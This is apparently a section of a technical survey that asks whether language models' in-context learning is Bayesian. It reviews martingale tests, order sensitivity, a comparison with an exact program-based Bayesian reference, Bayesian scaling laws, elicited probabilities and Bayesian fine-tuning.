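Small transformers come close to exact Bayesian predictions on some synthetic tasks, but researchers could check this only because they had chosen the prior themselves. Nobody knows the prior over tasks in the text used to train large language models. People who call such a model Bayesian may mean that its forecasts are exactly coherent, meaning they could all come from a single prior over tasks. They may mean only that its predictions improve with examples about as a Bayesian's would. Or they may treat the Bayesian predictor as a useful idealisation even where models fall short of it. These claims need different evidence, and most of the dispute has been about exact coherence.

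### Coin flips that a model fills in for itself

Flips of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable in the sense introduced earlier: a coherent model gives them the same joint probability in any order. Its forecasts then also have the martingale property, which formally requires the same forecast for the next observation as for any later one:

$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n).$$

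If a coin comes up heads twice in three flips and the prior on its bias is uniform, the Bayesian forecast for heads is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Suppose the Bayesian then draws a fourth flip from this forecast and treats it as data. The forecast rises to 4/6 if the flip is heads, which has probability 0.6, and falls to 3/6 if it is tails, which has probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before. An invented flip contains no information about the coin, so adding any number of flips drawn this way leaves the forecast unchanged on average.

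A predictor that puts 80% of its weight on this Bayesian forecast and 20% on the latest outcome can change its average forecast without new evidence. After heads, heads, tails, its forecast for heads is 0.48. If it invents the next flip by drawing from that forecast, its average forecast for heads on the following flip rises to 0.48 × 0.73 + 0.52 × 0.40 = 0.56.

Failing the martingale test is stronger evidence against Bayesian prediction than passing it is evidence for it. For example, a predictor of coin flips that always moves its probability of heads a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) has the martingale property. But if it starts at 0.5, its forecast is 0.495 after heads then tails and 0.505 after tails then heads. Its forecast depends on the order of the flips, so it does not treat them as exchangeable.

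### The first direct test

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applies this test to language models. In its example, a drug company is halfway through a 100-patient trial and uses a language model to generate data for the remaining 50 patients. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates patients, the company's decision may depend on how many patients the model generates and in what order.

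Falck and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave each model a set of observations and had it generate many continuations. They then checked whether the average outcome drifted along these continuations and whether the relation between earlier and later outcomes changed, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian model that had a broad prior.

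| Data | Observations shown | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads | 50 | Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed in the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100, violations were more frequent. |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | Over 50 generated numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. |
| Sentences recording whether patients had a symptom and a disease | 80 | Over 40 generated records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both violated it. |

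They also estimated each model's uncertainty about the coin's bias from how much its continuations differed. For a Bayesian, this spread should roughly halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. The spread shrank more slowly than that in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian pattern.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They expected some errors, since a small chance of error at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per step, 22% of 25-step continuations would contain an error, and 63% of 100-step ones. This buildup may explain why the longer coin sequences looked worse, but not why GPT-4 failed on short ones. They suggested that instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, may have made GPT-3.5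 and GPT-4 less coherent than the larger GPT-3.

### How an exact Bayesian can fail the test

The martingale test assumes that the next flip and a later one are interchangeable. But sentences in a story or steps in a proof are not interchangeable, so a model trained on text has good reason to give some probability to processes in which order matters.

A predictor can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still violate the martingale property if its prior includes a process in which each flip depends on the previous one. Suppose a Bayesian thinks a sequence is equally likely to come from a fair coin or from a "sticky" process that repeats the previous outcome with probability 0.8. After heads, heads, tails, tails, the forecast for heads is 0.35. After tails, heads, tails, heads, it is 0.52, although the counts are the same. In the first case, the forecast for heads on the flip after next is 0.41,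 whereas the martingale property requires it to equal the 0.35 forecast for the next flip.

The results of Falck and colleagues therefore refute a more specific hypothesis, that the models treat such data as repeated draws from one fixed source. A defender of the Bayesian view can always propose another prior, but this defence has little content unless they name the prior in advance. It also doesn't help the drug company, which knows that the order of its patients is irrelevant and needs forecasts that don't depend on it.

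### What sensitivity to order costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable and ask how much accuracy this costs. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q_g$ the model's forecast when it sees the examples in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of its forecasts over orders. The expected extra loss from using one random order is then

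$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \mathrm{KL}(b \,\Vert\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\Vert\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0,$$

where $J$ is the part due to order. If the Bayesian forecast is 0.6 and the model gives 0.5 in one order and 0.7 in the other, its average is exactly right, and $J$ is about 0.03 bits. A visible change in a probability can thus be cheap in terms of loss.

Chlon and colleagues tested the open model Qwen2.5 with 256 coin flips in the prompt. After they mixed in 1% uniform guessing, its extra loss per forecast was 0.020 bits at 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits at 14 billion. Almost any sensible method gives the same forecast after 256 flips, so results from small samples are stronger evidence. After four observations, the 7-billion-parameter model's order-averaged forecasts were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies, by 0.13 bits for coins and 0.76 bits for sequences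 of four symbols. The match was looser on regression data. With one input variable, the extra loss on the next digit was 0.39 bits after 25 examples and 0.13 bits after 100.

They traced much of the sensitivity to position encoding, the signal that tells a transformer where each token is. When they restarted the position numbers at every example, the variance between orders fell by a factor of 21 and the loss rose by only 0.02 nats. On a task where the first example determined the answer, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. Position encoding therefore causes unwanted sensitivity when the data are exchangeable, but is necessary when order carries meaning. Small transformers trained without position encoding showed no sensitivity to order, though their design guaranteed this result.

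The extra loss from using a single order also varies between tasks and models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the loss by 0.002 nats. When Qwen2.5 answered questions from retrieved passages, averaging over their order lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token, about ten times as much as for Llama 3.1.

These results are compatible with the violations that Falck and colleagues found. An extra loss of 0.01 bits per flip adds up to 1 bit over 100 flips, so a model can be nearly right at every step and still drift noticeably over a long continuation. Sensitivity to the order of the examples doesn't support gradient descent on the whole set either, because that also ignores order.

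### A comparison with 86 million programs

Another approach is to choose a prior over tasks and compare models with its exact posterior. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, August 2026) does this with short computer programs. The programming language has five instructions, which move left or right along a tape of bits, flip a bit, and begin or end a loop. Ozelim and Zenil ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions and gave shorter programs more prior weight. To predict an output, the Bayes-optimal reference discards every program that contradicts the evidence and averages the outputs of the rest by weight.

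In one task, models saw up to eight input–output pairs from a hidden program and predicted its output for a new input. In the other, they predicted a program's output one symbol at a time, choosing between 0, 1 and "end". Ozelim and Zenil scored the models' probabilities on a scale from 0 for the worst possible forecasts to 1 for the reference. A simple baseline, which treats the output as if someone had typed it by pressing keys for 0, 1 and "end" at random, scores 0.5.

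Of the 46 models that exposed their probabilities, 45 scored below the baseline and one, gpt-oss-20b, matched it. Yet models answered up to 92% of the queries correctly after eight examples. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o reached this accuracy but scored only 0.43 for its probabilities. GPT-5.6, from July 2026, had an accuracy of 86% and a score of 0.33.

Across 32 models with 0.8 to 675 billion parameters, accuracy tended to rise with size (rank correlation 0.39), but the score for probabilities hardly did (0.10). The sample is too small to rule out a moderate relationship between size and the probability score, since the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.26 to 0.43.

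Adding examples often turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. The models lost 6,545 correct answers and gained 13,702, about one loss for every two gains. The reference had one loss for every nine gains and always recovered, whereas 24% of the tasks that a model had solved at some point ended with a wrong answer.

A loss of this kind doesn't by itself violate Bayes' rule. Suppose the true program has a probability of 0.2, a wrong program that gives the same answer has 0.5, and another wrong program that gives a different answer has 0.3. The correct answer leads by 0.7 to 0.3. If the next example rules out the first wrong program, the probability of the correct answer falls to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and it loses its lead, even though the true program has become more probable. Repeated losses that never recover are harder to explain this way. The mistakes also suggest something simpler than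 inference over programs, since 41% of wrong answers were exact copies of an output in the prompt, rising to 70% with eight examples.

### What the program test can and cannot settle

The prompts told the models that a fixed program had produced the data, but did not describe the programming language, the limit on length or the preference for short programs. A low score may therefore mean that a model updates badly, or that it updates well from a different prior over programs. Ozelim and Zenil did not retest the models with the full description, which would distinguish between these explanations.

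The reference also predicted some of the test data poorly. Ozelim and Zenil selected tasks to cover different output lengths and levels of complexity, so the tasks did not follow the reference's prior. On the symbol-by-symbol task, the reference had an average loss of 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the baseline, and 39 of 80 model runs predicted the data better than the reference did. A low score therefore means that a model's predictions are far from one particular posterior, and the model may still predict the data well.

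About 89% of the distance on this task came from predictions of when the output would end. No output was shorter than three symbols, but the reference often predicted an earlier end. The main result holds with the "end" symbol left out, since 69 of 80 runs were still farther from the reference than the baseline was. However, leaving it out changed the ranking of models almost completely. The finding that scale hardly affects the probabilities is mostly about predicting where outputs end. The leading commercial models ran with their reasoning switched off or at a minimum, because providers expose probabilities only in those modes.

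More examples narrowed the gap on the input–output tasks. One of the 81 runs beat the baseline when all numbers of examples were included, and 25 did with at least seven examples. The average was still slightly below 0.5.

Ozelim and Zenil address the unknown prior with the earlier bound on the extra loss from not knowing the task. Here, a Bayesian's total loss on the true output sequence is at most $\log_2 (1/w)$ bits, where $w$ is the prior probability of that sequence.

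The models' total loss was more than 10 bits on 87% of nearly 24,000 sequences, so any Bayesian account of those forecasts must assign the true sequence a prior probability below one in 1,024. The loss was more than 20 bits on 39% of sequences, which requires a prior probability below one in a million. A second bound limits how far a Bayesian predictor can fall behind the reference, depending on how much prior weight it gives the reference. To account for the models' forecasts on 30% of sequences, that weight would have to be below one in 1,024.

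The bounds only partly answer the objection. They show how improbable the truth must be under a rival explanation, but probabilities that low are not absurd here. At 2.65 bits per symbol and 6.5 symbols per sequence, the reference's own loss averaged about 17 bits per sequence. Each sequence has at most nine symbols to predict, including the end, so a prior that gives the truth a very low probability may not have had time to recover. A loss that stayed high over longer sequences would be more convincing. In the second half of these sequences, the models' loss was still about 2.3 bits per symbol, but most of that came from the "end" symbol, and the loss on the bits in the sequence was already falling.

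The study is strong evidence that these models do not share the reference's prior over programs, but weaker evidence about how they update. The unstable answers are the result most worth following up.

### Bayesian learning curves

Even an incoherent predictor may improve with examples at the rate that Bayes' rule implies. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this rate. Let task $m$ have prior probability $\rho_m$ and give each example a probability of $P_m$. After $n$ such examples, the posterior predictive probability of another is

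$$p_n = \frac{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m \rho_m P_m^{\,n}} .$$

The predictions in the earlier film-review example follow this law. To fit real models, Arora and colleagues replaced $n$ with $Kn$, where $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. With $K = 0.5$, the probability after one film review would be 0.44 instead of 0.65. In this simple setting, the fitted law matches Bayes' rule only when $K = 1$, so it also describes learners that don't follow Bayes' rule.

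They compared the law with three standard curves that have no Bayesian justification. One test used small transformers trained on the hidden Markov data of Xie and colleagues. They fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points and used it to predict the rest. The other test fitted whole curves for seven language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The errors are relative to the average probability:

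| Curve | Error in predicting later points, small transformers | Error in fitting the whole curve, language models |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Logistic curve | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bounded power law | 0.114 | 0.164 |

The Bayesian law extrapolated best on the synthetic data, and its fitted priors were roughly uniform, like the true ones. On the language models, most differences between the curves were not statistically significant, although the logistic curve did slightly better than the Bayesian law. Arora and colleagues conclude that the language models' behavior is compatible with Bayesian learning. They do not claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian, and average learning curves are too smooth and too similar to determine whether they are.

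### Asking a model for its beliefs

Researchers can also ask a model for probabilities directly and check them against Bayes' rule. In the first study of *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They asked each model for the probability that each person was the doctor, then asked again after adding that one of these people had recently performed surgery. They also asked for estimates of how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so that they could calculate the posterior implied by each model's own figures.

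The stated posteriors were close to the calculated ones, but the problem was very easy. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at zero, which makes the surgeon certain to be the doctor whatever the prior. The answers also depended on the order of the questions. Claude gave a posterior of 100% every time when it estimated the shares first, but its median posterior was 95% when it estimated them last. People in an earlier study showed a smaller effect of the same kind. These models could combine stated probabilities sensibly, but this is little evidence of whether they infer a task from examples in the same way.

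### The Bayesian predictor as a yardstick and a teacher

An idealisation can be useful even if it does not describe models accurately. In the program test, the Bayesian reference shows how few examples a task requires under its prior. The typical model needed about two and a half times as many on the tasks it solved, a comparison that accuracy alone could not provide.

The ideal predictor can also supply training data. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied a task with five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. An exact Bayesian assistant infers how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. They compared two versions of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, one trained on the Bayesian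 assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and the other trained on the user's true choices.

The model with Bayesian training matched the assistant's recommendation in 84% of cases and the other fine-tuned model in 69%, while the original model was near the chance level of one in three. When the Bayesian-trained model was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the third. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change either fine-tuned model's accuracy. Stable accuracy is a weaker property than exchangeability, because individual recommendations could change while the average stays the same.

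The optimality argument implies that training on true choices should also lead towards Bayesian forecasts, since the best forecast of a choice averages over the user's possible preferences. But a true choice reveals only the outcome, while the Bayesian assistant's recommendation reflects what someone could reasonably infer from the evidence so far. Training on these recommendations apparently made the inference easier to learn from limited data.

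Tsvilodub and colleagues also used linear probes to recover the inferred user preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models. The probes were more accurate on the model with Bayesian training. When they transferred this model's internal beliefs to the other model, the other model agreed with the Bayesian assistant more often, though still less often than the Bayesian-trained model did. The difference in agreement therefore comes partly from what the models infer about the user and partly from how they turn that inference into a recommendation.
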